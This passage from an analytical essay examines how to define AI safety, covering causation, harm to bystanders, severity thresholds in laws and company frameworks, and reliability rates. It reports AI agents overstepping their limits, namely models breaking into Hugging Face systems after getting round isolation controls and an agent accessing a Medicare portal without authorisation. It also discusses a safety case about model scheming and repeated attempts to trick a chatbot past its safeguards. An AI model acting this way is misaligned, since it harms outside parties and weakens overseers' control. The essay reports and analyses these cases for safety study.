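A definition based on serious harm can distinguish the treatments, but a test that requires only more good than harm cannot, because benefit minus harm always equals the overall gain in expected utility over the default.

However, nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular patient without the treatment, so estimating the harm requires a causal model as well as outcome data. The chatbot's operator has the same problem. A chatbot that prevents 30 injuries and causes 10 leads to the same number of injuries as one that prevents 20 and causes none, so even a perfect experiment comparing the injury rates of users and non-users would not show which of the two the operator has.

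Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action rather than a default utility. Suppose a doctor prescribes a medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines and the doctor followed them, the measured harm is zero, even though the doctor clearly, if accidentally, harmed the patient. Choosing "no treatment" as the default would avoid this result, so the objection applies only to some default actions. It would apply to a chatbot whose default was to say whatever the leading chatbots say. An operator that matched its competitors would then be counted as causing no harm, however bad their advice was.

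### When the user is also a cause

An injury usually has several causes, and a user's own decisions may be among them. Suppose the chatbot misstates a dose but tells the parent to check with a pharmacist. The parent ignores the notice, and the toddler is injured. The toddler would have been fine if the chatbot had given the correct dose or the parent had checked with a pharmacist, so the wrong answer and the parent's decision to ignore the notice are both causes. Compared with a default in which the toddler stays healthy, the chatbot's answer harmed the toddler.

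But if a user with chest pain ignores the chatbot's advice to call an ambulance and goes to bed, no better answer was available, unless a more forceful one would have persuaded him. Without a better alternative, the second condition fails, so the chatbot didn't harm him.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a crash in which the driver's inattention played a part. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on failed to brake for a truck crossing a highway in Florida, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla stressed that drivers need to stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. US accident investigators acknowledged the errors of both drivers, but also found that the car's design permitted long periods of disengagement and that the car could not identify a truck crossing its path.

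Following Leveson, Dobbe treats operator error as a product of the operator's working environment. Investigators who trace a chain of events back to a human mistake may stop there and overlook the design that made the mistake likely. Similarly, a chatbot operator who knows that most users ignore the pharmacist notice can't reasonably exclude injuries to those users from its count because the notice was there.

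Counting every cause can include too much. The toddler would also have been fine if the parent's phone had been broken, so the two conditions imply that the phone harmed the toddler by working. One way to avoid this is to consider only reasonable alternative ways to design or run the system. Dobbe recommends drawing a system's boundaries to include those conditions for accidents over which its designers have some control. The phone's maker has no control over medical advice, and a broken phone isn't a safer design. The chatbot's developer, however, can work on both the accuracy of the answer and the way a warning appears.

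Misuse is a harder case. Suppose a user pretends to be worried about an accident, asks a chatbot which dose of a medicine is dangerous, and uses the answer to poison a relative. If the chatbot had refused, the relative would have stayed healthy, so the chatbot and the user both caused the harm.

If the poisoner could have found the dose in a textbook, this is another case of preemption, and the chatbot is still a cause under the full definition of causation, though not under the simple one. Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels of 2023, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe them, treated dangerous information as a lesser concern if it didn't significantly improve on search engines or textbooks. That comparison helps a developer decide whether a refusal would protect anyone, but it is a poor way to count harms that have already occurred, for the same reason that the rebels' plans don't excuse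 the drone.

Definitions of safety treat these cases differently depending on whether they mention intention or foreseeability. *What Is AI Safety?* quotes two descriptions of the field that are limited to "unintended" behaviour, one from an influential 2016 research agenda and one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A misstated dose is unintended, so it counts even if the user ignored a notice. It is unclear whether the poisoning counts, because the poisoner intended it and the developer didn't. Lin and colleagues' distinction would make a deliberate attack on the system a matter of security, but it is less clear how to classify a case in which someone asks a question and lies about why. The Wikipedia definition quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* avoids this difficulty by including misuse as well as accidents.

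ISO/IEC counts harm from misuse if the misuse is readily predictable from human behaviour. Ignoring a notice certainly qualifies, and so does some malicious use, since anyone who runs 10 million medical conversations a day can expect a few users to have bad intentions. Kroll and colleagues would likewise count both cases if analysts had foreseen them and listed the injuries as losses. Under D'Alessandro's definition, the answer might depend on how well the poisoner hid his purpose, because harm that follows from a careful reply to an innocent-looking question may not be "undue". Schwitzgebel's definition is similarly difficult to apply, because it's unclear whether a deceived chatbot is acting against the relative's interests.

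The strictest standard comes from the National Science Foundation workshop. According to *Science of Safe AI*, designers must assume that users will make errors, game systems and use them in unintended ways, and must ensure that the system causes no harm regardless of what users do. Taken literally, this would rule out any useful health chatbot, because almost any fact about medicines could help a poisoner. The standard is more workable if it means that harms involving careless or malicious users count towards the system's total harm, and the system is safe if that total is still low enough.

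The definition of safety as the reliable absence of serious harm mentions neither intention nor foreseeability. If the chatbot caused the poisoning, the poisoner's intentions don't rule it out as a safety failure. But the definition covers only harm to people who interact with the system, and the poisoned relative never did.

### People who never used the system

The restriction to people who interact with the system excludes even the injured toddler, since it was the parent who talked to the chatbot.

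It also excludes harm that an AI agent does to outsiders while working for someone else. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A month earlier, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

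Neither organisation was affected as a user of the agents. It isn't clear that either incident caused serious harm to any person, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. But under the restricted definition, even if an agent had deleted the records of patients who had never used it and some of them had died as a result, those deaths would not count against its safety.

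If a website "interacts" with whoever breaks into it, then a pedestrian interacts with the car that hits him, and the restriction no longer excludes anyone whom a system directly harms. It would be clearer to drop the restriction.

One reason to count only harm to users is consent. Users can choose whether to use a system, read its warnings, weigh the risk against the benefit, and stop. When people ask whether a ladder or a medicine is safe, they often mean safe for the person using it, which this definition would cover. Consent is a reason to tolerate more risk to users, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk to bystanders, who have not agreed to it and many of whom get no benefit. A better way to account for consent would be to report the rates of harm to users and bystanders separately, perhaps with a stricter limit for bystanders.

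The other reason is that harm to users is easier to measure. The chatbot's operator has a record of every conversation and can contact users to find out what happened to them, but it doesn't know who else acted on the advice or was harmed by it. This is a serious obstacle to measuring the rate of harm, but the rate exists even if the operator can't measure it. Bystanders also don't always need a separate unit of exposure, since a mile of driving exposes pedestrians as well as passengers, and a conversation about a toddler's medicine exposes the toddler as well as the user.

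In established engineering practice, a system can be unsafe because it harms people who don't use it. Leveson's chemical plant, for example, is unsafe because it makes its neighbours ill.

A definition of safety limited to users could miss a great deal of harm, as a scandal over childcare benefits in the Netherlands shows. Dobbe recounts that the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and that the Dutch data protection agency concluded that a risk classification system had been used. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles, and there were forced divorces and suicides. Dobbe thinks AI systems played a central role in these harms, although the scandal was still under investigation when he wrote. The users of such a system are officials, who can be safe even when the families they investigate are harmed.

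These families are a large group, but we can count the harm to each one. Other harms to groups are harder to assign to particular people. *Science of Safe AI* includes "communities" among the perspectives from which people should consider safety. Some governments and research institutes want AI safety to cover systemic harms such as discrimination and misinformation, though Habli left open whether those two belong under safety.

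Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, oppose this extension. They argue that it would stretch safety engineering to cover many undesirable outcomes, and that engineers' existing methods can't adequately identify, analyse or evaluate such risks. They would leave systemic harms to the broader subject of ethical AI, but would add psychological harm to the physical harms that safety already covers.

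The argument for excluding systemic harms seems right about harms such as a decline in democratic norms, which nobody could count per million conversations. It is weaker when a systemic cause leads to identifiable injuries. If a biased medical system repeatedly denies treatment to members of one ethnic group and some of them die, those deaths are serious harms to people and belong in the count, even though their cause is systemic. A definition could therefore cover everyone a system seriously harms without trying to measure damage to society as a whole.

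The word "people" in the definition excludes animals. D'Alessandro's definition leaves room for other sentient beings, and Fearnley and colleagues note that safety assessments concerned with environmental damage often include animals. Suppose an AI system controls the ventilation in a chicken shed and lets 20,000 hens suffocate. Hens can suffer, so this sets back their interests, and counting only the farmer's financial loss would miss most of the harm.

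Including animals would require a severity scale that works across species and a default for animals whose normal lives may already be bad. It would also mean that a system designed to kill animals, such as an automated slaughter line, reliably causes serious harm when it works as intended. Some would accept that conclusion, and others would take it as a reason to restrict "safe" to humans. A practical compromise is to state who a safety claim covers, such as by calling the ventilation system "safe for the farm's workers".

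### The model and its deployment

D'Alessandro imagines a dishonest and abusive chatbot in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can interact with only a few researchers, who know better than to let its insults bother them. He uses the example to show that an AI's behaviour can be safe but morally unacceptable. It also raises the question of whether the model itself is safe or only its deployment is, since the same model might do serious harm if a company offered it to lonely teenagers.

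Ordinary speech allows both ways of talking. We say that zoo visitors are safe from the tiger, but we still call the tiger dangerous rather than safe because of what it would do without the fence.

Dobbe argues that safety depends on deployment because it emerges from the whole arrangement of technology, people and institutions, so no choice about the model alone can secure it. Participants in the National Science Foundation workshop also agreed that safety depends on context, which *Science of Safe AI* illustrates with the robot that spills water.

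The definition based on serious harm fits this view because it relies on a rate of harm per exposure, and a model stored on a disk has no exposures and so no rate. Once somebody deploys the model, the rate depends on who talks to it, what it can do besides talking, and who checks its answers. The word "safe", used without qualification, covers a system's foreseeable uses. The abusive chatbot is safe in the sandbox, but calling it "safe" without qualification would be misleading if its developer were about to release it to the public.

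A safety claim about a deployment also depends on how the model is contained. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had controls meant to isolate its models from the internet, but the models circumvented them. When a capable agent can break into other computers, the claim may depend mostly on the sandbox. The sandbox may matter less for a chatbot that can only type insults, since any harm would depend more on how the researchers react to them.

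The people around a system can change too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would invalidate an earlier safety assessment. Similarly, the abusive chatbot could become unsafe without any change to the model if a vulnerable new employee joined the researchers.

Tying safety to deployment makes it easier for companies to blame one another. A developer can say the model was safe in the deployments it tested, and the company using the model can say it relied on the developer. Dobbe proposes deciding in advance who is responsible for each safety constraint, including those the designers cannot enforce themselves. For the health chatbot, the developer might be responsible for ensuring that doses are correct, and a clinic using the chatbot might be responsible for having a nurse read the answers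 before patients do.

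## Which harms are serious

If a user dies because a health chatbot misstated a dose, nearly everyone would call that a serious harm, and hardly anyone would say the same if the chatbot wasted an hour of the user's time. But many harms that people worry about fall in between, such as a panic attack, an emptied savings account, or a month in hospital followed by a full recovery. The chatbot's rate of serious harm depends on which of these count as serious.

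Engineers, lawmakers and AI companies have defined serious harm by the kind of harm, how badly it affects one person, and how many people it affects.

### The kind of harm and its severity for one person

Safety engineers start with the kind of harm, traditionally harm to health, property or the environment. For health, they have mostly worried about death, broken bones, burns and severe psychological injury (Fearnley and Habli, 2025, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*).

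This list can't separate serious harms from minor ones. It covers a scratched bumper as damage to property and a bruise as damage to health, but it doesn't obviously cover a year in prison on false evidence, unless the prisoner's health suffers. Engineers who use the list deal with scratches and bruises later, when they ask whether the risk is acceptable. A definition of safety that refers to serious harm has to exclude minor harms from the start.

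The simplest definition of a serious harm is one that kills someone or leaves a lasting injury. This is close to ordinary usage, and a single victim is enough. But "lasting" excludes a month on a ventilator if the patient recovers, and "injury" excludes the losses of the Dutch families who had to sell their homes after being falsely accused of fraud. It seems better to use death and lasting injury as reference points, and to count any other harm that a reasonable person would mind roughly as much. Losing a home would usually qualify, and so would severe depression.

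Psychological harm is the hardest to place on this scale. Fearnley and colleagues want safety engineers to include it, and they count even temporary frustration or sadness as harm. They think a higher bar, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, would miss much of what users experience. This doesn't commit them to calling every chatbot that frustrates people unsafe, since the risk can still be acceptable. A definition that counts only serious harms usually leads to the same conclusion, because frustration falls below its threshold. The two approaches could differ if a chatbot frustrated millions of people, which raises the separate question of whether many minor harms can add up to a serious one.

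The same output can also do very different amounts of harm to different people. Fearnley and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Gemini chatbot a question about American households and got a reply calling him a burden on society and asking him to die. Some people would laugh at this, but it could be dangerous for someone who was already suicidal. They also describe a 2024 lawsuit in which Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.ai chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company denied the allegations. If she was right, the harm was a death, which is serious on any test based on harm to an individual, so a harm that begins with a conversation is not necessarily mild.

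### The number of victims

Some recent American laws on the most capable AI models use the number of victims instead. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, addresses "catastrophic risk". A California Assembly committee's analysis defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), more than $1 billion in property damage also qualifies, and the deaths or damage must come from a single incident. One of the law's scenarios is a model that helps someone create or release a chemical weapon.

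While the bill was before the legislature, the number changed from more than 100 people in an earlier California Assembly analysis to more than 50 in the later one. Either number is defensible, and nothing about the harms requires one rather than the other.

New York's RAISE Act sets the same threshold of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, according to Barrett and colleagues' (2026) summary in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

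By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" to include the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. If the chatbot's advice killed one user, this could be a serious incident in Europe, but it would be far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. The two laws are compatible because the European term covers accidents that somebody should report after they happen, while the Californian term covers disasters that developers should try to prevent.

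The Californian threshold would be a bad definition of "serious" for deciding whether a system is safe. The chatbot contributes to 10 serious injuries a day, which adds up to more than 50 within a week and about 3,650 in a year. But each injury results from a separate conversation, so on a natural reading no single incident has more than one victim. By this definition, the chatbot would cause no serious harm, even if its injury rate were a hundred times higher.

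It can also be unclear what counts as a single incident. Suppose that for one afternoon, a faulty update makes the chatbot tell users to take twice the recommended dose of a common painkiller, and 60 users are seriously injured. This could be one incident, because there was one faulty update, or 60, because there were 60 conversations. This problem is likely to be common with AI systems, since every copy of a model has the same faults.

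### Harms that happen regularly

Google DeepMind uses "severe harm" for incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, a much higher threshold than one death. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition in setting out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

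Google DeepMind doesn't set an exact threshold for severe harm. The permanent destruction of humanity is clearly severe, while any harm that already happens regularly is not. A fatal crash of a self-driving car therefore doesn't qualify, because people regularly die in crashes of ordinary cars. Google DeepMind thinks society, rather than the company, should decide about everything in between.

Their reason for having such a category is practical. With most risks, a developer can release a system in stages, watch for problems and fix them, much as engineers study car crashes to improve the next car. That approach doesn't work for a harm that must not happen even once. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis because they couldn't safely test it. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that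 other risks matter too.

This seems a good reason to treat some harms separately, but the rule about regular harms makes severity depend on frequency. A charitable reading is that regularity is just evidence that each event is fairly small. If a kind of event happens every week and humanity carries on, one more presumably isn't enough to significantly harm humanity.

Excluding harms that happen regularly has strange consequences if it is treated as a rule in its own right. If human drivers stopped having fatal crashes, a fatal crash of a self-driving car would no longer be excluded, although it would be no worse for the person who died. A harm could also stop counting as severe because it became more common. If attackers began using AI to cause a billion-dollar blackout every month, such blackouts would be regular and would no longer count as severe, even though they had become a bigger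 problem.

Whether a harm counts as regular also depends on how it is described. Fatal car crashes are regular, but crashes in which the car's software deliberately killed a pedestrian are not. Plane crashes that kill more than 50 people happen in most years, so an event could be large enough to meet the Californian definition and still arguably be a regular harm.

"Severe" in this sense can't replace "serious" in a definition of safety. If a system reliably caused severe harm, that harm would become regular and no longer count as severe, so no system could count as reliably harmful. The definition avoids this problem by separating how bad a harm is from how often it occurs.

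The injuries the chatbot causes also fall outside Shah and colleagues' plans for a second reason. They call a wrong answer a "mistake" if the system doesn't know it is harmful, and they exclude mistakes because ordinary safety engineering can make them much rarer. They admit that mistakes are so unlikely to cause severe harm partly because the bar for severe harm is so high.

### A safety case with no definition of severe harm

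The lack of a threshold makes it hard to check claims that depend on one. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The researchers argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

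Barrett and colleagues reviewed the company's safety case from outside. They found no formal definition of severe harm, no thresholds, no classification of harms by type, likelihood and ease of detection, and no explanation of why the safety case covered only severe harms. Its examples were persuasion, self-proliferation and cyberoffence, but these are things a model might do, and their results could range from a nuisance to a disaster.

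The reviewers knew about Shah and colleagues' view that society should decide what counts as severe. They replied that society has reached no consensus, so the company needs to say what scale of harm its argument covers. This seems right, because people outside the company can't easily object to a threshold they haven't been told.

The reviewers set their own threshold for severe harm at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They based it on the RAISE Act and a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. An incident with 60 deaths could therefore count as catastrophic under New York law but fall below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

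One part of the dispute depends on how severe harm is defined. The safety case assumed that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm and concluded that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes after deploying faulty code.

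The CrowdStrike failure is above the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half that amount. Google DeepMind could also reply that neither event significantly harmed humanity. Whether the assumption is false depends on a threshold that the safety case doesn't specify.

Barrett and colleagues called the safety case unusually explicit for a public argument of its kind. They weren't sure whether the company had used it to decide on a deployment or meant it only as research.

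The tests give different verdicts on the same deaths:

| Test | One death from a wrong dose | 60 deaths in one incident | 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or lasting injury to one person | serious | serious | serious |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | yes | yes | yes, each one |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | below the line | above the line | below the line |
| Barrett and colleagues' line for "severe" | below the line | below the line | below the line |
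| Shah and colleagues, "severe harm" | not severe if such deaths are regular | left to society | not severe if such deaths are regular |

### Concept creep

Disagreement about which harms matter has grown as people have applied the word "safety" to more of them. Fearnley and Habli describe this as concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the tendency of harm-related concepts to expand over time. A concept creeps vertically when it comes to include milder cases, and horizontally when it comes to include new kinds of cases. "Bullying" originally meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It expanded vertically to include unintentional or one-time acts, and horizontally to include the behavior of adults at work and messages online.

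Fearnley and Habli argue that the same has happened to "safety" in AI. Their main example of vertical creep is mental wellbeing. Engineers used to count trauma and other severe psychological damage as harm, but some researchers now want safety tests to cover a chatbot's effects on users' moods and emotions, or its use of offensive language. One cause is concern for vulnerable people, who may suffer badly from something most users would find mild.

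They also cite the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems that are likely to cause "physical or psychological harm", but that wording comes from the European Commission's original proposal. Lawmakers raised the threshold to "significant harm" in the Act as adopted.

Fearnley and Habli's examples of horizontal creep are systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or the erosion of democracy, and existential risk, such as human extinction. Systemic injustice is clearly a new kind of harm by the standards of traditional engineering. Existential risk is less clearly new, because engineers have always counted death as a harm, and extinction is in one way the same concern on an enormous scale. They reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's ability to create value. That does seem new, since people could lose control of their future without anyone being injured.

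They name two benefits of the expansion. First, risk assessments that look beyond technical faults can cover more of the ways a system hurts people, and how those harms interact. Second, when "safe" could mean many things, developers have to state which harms their safety cases cover and why. The Gemini safety case suggests that this second benefit isn't automatic.

The drawbacks of broadening "safety" are mostly conflict and confusion. Some researchers think that adding social injustice overloads the field. Others don't want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, two movements linked to work on extinction. And if "safety" covers nearly everything good about a system, a company can present a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the broader meaning is progress or regress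 overall, but they want people to be explicit about what they mean.

A severity line partly protects against vertical creep. Researchers can study a chatbot's effects on mood, and call those effects harms, without implying that a chatbot that makes people slightly sad is unsafe. The line doesn't protect against horizontal creep, and it isn't obvious that it should. It seems arbitrary to ignore a harm that is as bad for someone as a lasting injury just because engineers in the 1970s had no reason to think about it.

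### Should "safety" mean preventing catastrophe?

Some people would instead reserve "AI safety" for the largest harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, wants one name for preventing that and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes him as saying "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Albergotti largely agrees, and compares a broad concept of AI safety to asking the US agency for workplace safety to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He also worries that work against bioweapons would lose political support if people associated it with arguments about the ethnic diversity of generated images.

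Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that early work on safe algorithms always used a broad definition of safety, and that the people who want to narrow the term are the ones changing it.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini give the most detailed argument for a broad definition of the field. They defend the Safety Conception, under which AI safety covers harms of every size, against what they call the Catastrophic Conception, under which it is mainly about catastrophes from future systems. They ask which concept better explains what existing safety research has in common, and which would do more to reduce harm.

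On the first question, they point out that much of the field's central work has no special connection to catastrophe. Researchers who study how to make models resist attacks, or how to interpret what happens inside them, mostly experiment on current models and could apply their results to harms of any size. The same cause can also produce both large and small harms. For example, a language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because its training data contained both.

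On the second question, they compare two imagined research communities. One chooses projects by how much harm each would prevent, and the other automatically prioritises future catastrophes. The second community would pass over some projects that would prevent more harm than the ones it chose. It would also favour researchers who present their work as relevant to future systems, even when others had run much the same experiments.

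An obvious objection to this definition is that catastrophes would get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. If that work prevents the most harm, a community that judges projects on their merits will still put it first. They suspect that other work prevents more, but their argument doesn't depend on that suspicion.

This answer is persuasive if the community judges merits well. A community defined as choosing the most effective projects will naturally do better than one that isn't, but real research fields also respond to fashion, funding and politics, and these pressures are what worry Albergotti. A small group with a narrow goal might protect work on rare disasters better than a large field that was supposed to weigh everything fairly and didn't. But Yudkowsky's argument only supports having two names. It doesn't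 show that the narrower project should get the word "safety", since the term "catastrophic risk" is already available for it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's thesis is about a field of research, so only part of it applies to calling a system safe. On their conception, finding a way to stop the health chatbot wasting people's time counts as AI safety work because it reduces a harm. But wasting time didn't necessarily make the chatbot unsafe. Researchers can rank projects by value without deciding which harms are serious, but a regulator who has to call the chatbot safe or unsafe needs a cut-off.

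Their objection to arbitrary exclusions still applies. If a system's mistakes cost people their homes, the losses shouldn't be left out because they are economic, or because they happened to one family at a time. A catastrophe-only definition of a safe system is so implausible because it leaves out harms that happen to people one at a time. A chatbot that killed one user every day would be safe under that definition, as long as it never killed many at once.

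It therefore seems best to define "serious" by how bad a harm is for one person, and to use "catastrophic" for incidents with many victims. Anyone who claims that a system is safe should state both thresholds in advance, and could also divide serious harms into classes, each with its own permitted rate. Using separate terms also lets people say accurately that a system like the daily killer poses no catastrophic risk but is still unsafe.

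## How reliable a system has to be

A developer might count only death and comparably bad harms as serious, and say its chatbot "reliably" avoids them. That claim has no definite meaning until the developer also states what counts as one exposure, which conditions of use the claim covers, and how often serious harm may occur. The same chatbot can count as safe or unsafe depending on these choices.

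### One rate, several risks

The health chatbot contributes to a serious injury in 1 conversation in a million. Someone who has five conversations a day has 1,825 in a year, so the chance of at least one serious injury in that year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,825 ≈ 0.18%

or about 1 in 550. Over 50 years it is nearly 9%. Someone who uses the chatbot once a month has a yearly risk of about 1 in 83,000. The service as a whole, meanwhile, causes about 10 serious injuries a day, or 3,650 a year.

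A user with one question could reasonably ignore a 1 in a million risk, but a regulator could not ignore 3,650 serious injuries a year. The heavy user is the least likely to notice the problem, because no single conversation seems risky and the risk only reaches 0.18% over a year of conversations.

The calculation assumes that a user's conversations are independent and equally risky, which is unrealistic. Most may be about colds and diets, and nearly all the danger may be in the few about medicines. A healthy 25-year-old's risk is probably much lower than 0.18%, while someone with six prescriptions probably has a higher risk.

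Aviation has the same difficulty with units. Accident rates can be measured per million flights, departures or flight hours, and the International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because time exposed to risk "relates best to our lives". But if most accidents happen during take-off and landing, an airline that flies ten-hour routes will look about ten times safer per hour than one that flies one-hour routes, even though a passenger has the same chance of dying on either flight.

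The chatbot's operator could also make the rate sound lower by choosing a different unit. If an average conversation contains 20 messages, 1 injury in a million conversations is the same rate as 1 in 20 million messages. An AI agent that works unattended overnight may have no conversations, so hours or completed tasks would be a better unit. Whatever the unit, converting the rate into a yearly risk per person helps people compare it with the other risks in their lives.

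### The conditions of use

A rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 needed little further scrutiny because it had worked well in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways. Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

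For the chatbot, a rate of 1 in a million might cover only ordinary use, by people who describe their symptoms honestly and read the whole answer, or it might also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a parent skipping the warning. The operator can reasonably combine both kinds of use into one average if it knows roughly how common each is, but deliberate attacks are harder to include.

If one conversation a day is an attempt to trick the chatbot into helping a poisoner, and 1 attempt in 50 succeeds and leads to a serious injury, these attempts add only 1 injury per 500 million conversations. That hardly changes the overall rate, but an attacker can keep trying. Someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the wording that worked, so last year's injury rate would be a poor guide to future injuries.

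Attackers look for exactly the conversations in which the system fails, so a claim about attacks should describe the effort an attack takes, such as how many skilled testers can get past the safeguards in a week. *Science of Safe AI* similarly puts "miles driven without accident" and resistance to adversaries under separate types of safety.

### Frequency and disposition

"Reliably" can mean that a system rarely causes serious harm (the frequency reading) or that it wouldn't cause serious harm under conditions that could easily arise (the disposition reading). Fragility is also a disposition. A wine glass that has spent 40 years in a cupboard is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it.

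Suppose a chatbot confuses a new blood thinner with a common vitamin that has almost the same name, and will recommend ten times the safe dose to anyone who asks about the drug. The drug reaches pharmacies next Monday, when thousands of people a day will start asking about it. Nobody has asked yet, so the chatbot's record is perfect. On the disposition reading it is already unsafe, and this seems right, since an operator who knew about the error shouldn't wait for the first injury to fix it.

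The space shuttle had completed 24 missions before *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Its rubber seals could fail in cold weather, and Kroll and colleagues recount that some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the risk. The seals had this weakness even when the shuttle launched in warm weather. A hazard exists before any loss occurs, so engineers can call a system dangerous before anyone gets hurt.

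Part of the disagreement goes away if "frequency" means the expected rate over foreseeable use instead of the record so far. Monday's questions would then count against the chatbot today. But an expected rate is still an average, and averages can hide a dangerous disposition. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is about a certain heart medicine, the chatbot always misstates its dose, and 1 in 10 of the people who ask are seriously injured. If the chatbot does no other harm, its overall rate is

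1/100,000 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

A system could meet a limit of 1 in a million for serious injury even if anyone who asked it about a particular medicine had a 10% chance of being seriously injured.

The readings can also differ in the other direction. If a lightning strike corrupts a single answer and somebody is hurt, the injury belongs in the chatbot's record but is little evidence of how the chatbot would behave in ordinary conditions.

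Taken alone, the disposition reading is too strict, or at least too vague. Some odd series of questions will probably lead any current chatbot to say something dangerous, and it's unclear how odd a series can be and still count as one that "could easily arise". A workable rule would set one limit on the average rate of serious harm and another, perhaps looser, on the rate within each type of situation that people can recognise in advance. The types have to be recognisable in advance because, after an injury, someone can always describe the conversation so narrowly that harm was certain.

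Combining absolute and statistical requirements is also a technical problem. Aviation regulators have done it in ordinary English for decades, but participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* asked how a formal language could include both kinds of safety definition.

### The aviation scale

*System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on how makers of large aircraft can show that their systems comply with the agency's safety rules. It divides failures into five classes by the severity of their effects and permits lower probabilities for more severe failures.

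| Class | Effect on passengers | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | inconvenience | no limit |
| Minor | physical discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

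Severity here depends partly on the number of victims. A failure that kills one passenger counts as hazardous, and a failure that kills two counts as catastrophic.

The limit of 1 in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than 1 severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Checking every possible failure against that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and allowed each an equal share of the total, 1 in a billion flight hours.

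So the figure applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. If the chatbot's operator set limits the same way, listing 100 ways it could seriously injure people and allowing each to happen in 1 in a million conversations, the total could reach 1 in 10,000 conversations, or 1,000 serious injuries a day.

The chatbot could fall short of aviation's standards. If its average conversation lasts six minutes, 1 serious injury in a million conversations is 1 in 100,000 hours of use. This is 100 times the limit for a hazardous failure if a single kind of failure causes all the injuries, but if 100 kinds cause equal shares, each kind just meets the limit. The comparison is a little unfair, since people spend less time asking about their health than on a long flight, but it gives an idea of how demanding "reliably" can be.

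The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of catastrophic failure. A calculation of 1 in a billion doesn't satisfy the rule if experience indicates that such a failure can occur. The design must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. This second requirement is about disposition, because engineers have to assume that a part will fail and then work out what the aircraft would do.

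The FAA counts several failures as one if nobody can show that they are independent. AI developers could easily overlook this. Suppose the chatbot misses 1 dangerous dose in 1,000, and its operator adds a second copy of the same model to check its answers. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1 dangerous dose in a million. But the copies have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes, so in the worst case the second catches nothing that the first missed. Checking doses against a pharmacist's database would be a better safeguard, because it would be less likely to have the same errors.

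A scale like the FAA's also limits some minor harms, whereas the two-part definition limits only serious ones. The FAA's limit on passengers' physical discomfort is very lax, and manufacturers don't have to show numerically that they meet it. Its scale has no limit for inconvenience, so an hour lost to useless advice probably wouldn't count under either standard. Headaches and nausea caused by bad advice would count under a scale like the FAA's but not under the two-part definition.

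### Safety integrity levels and tolerable risk

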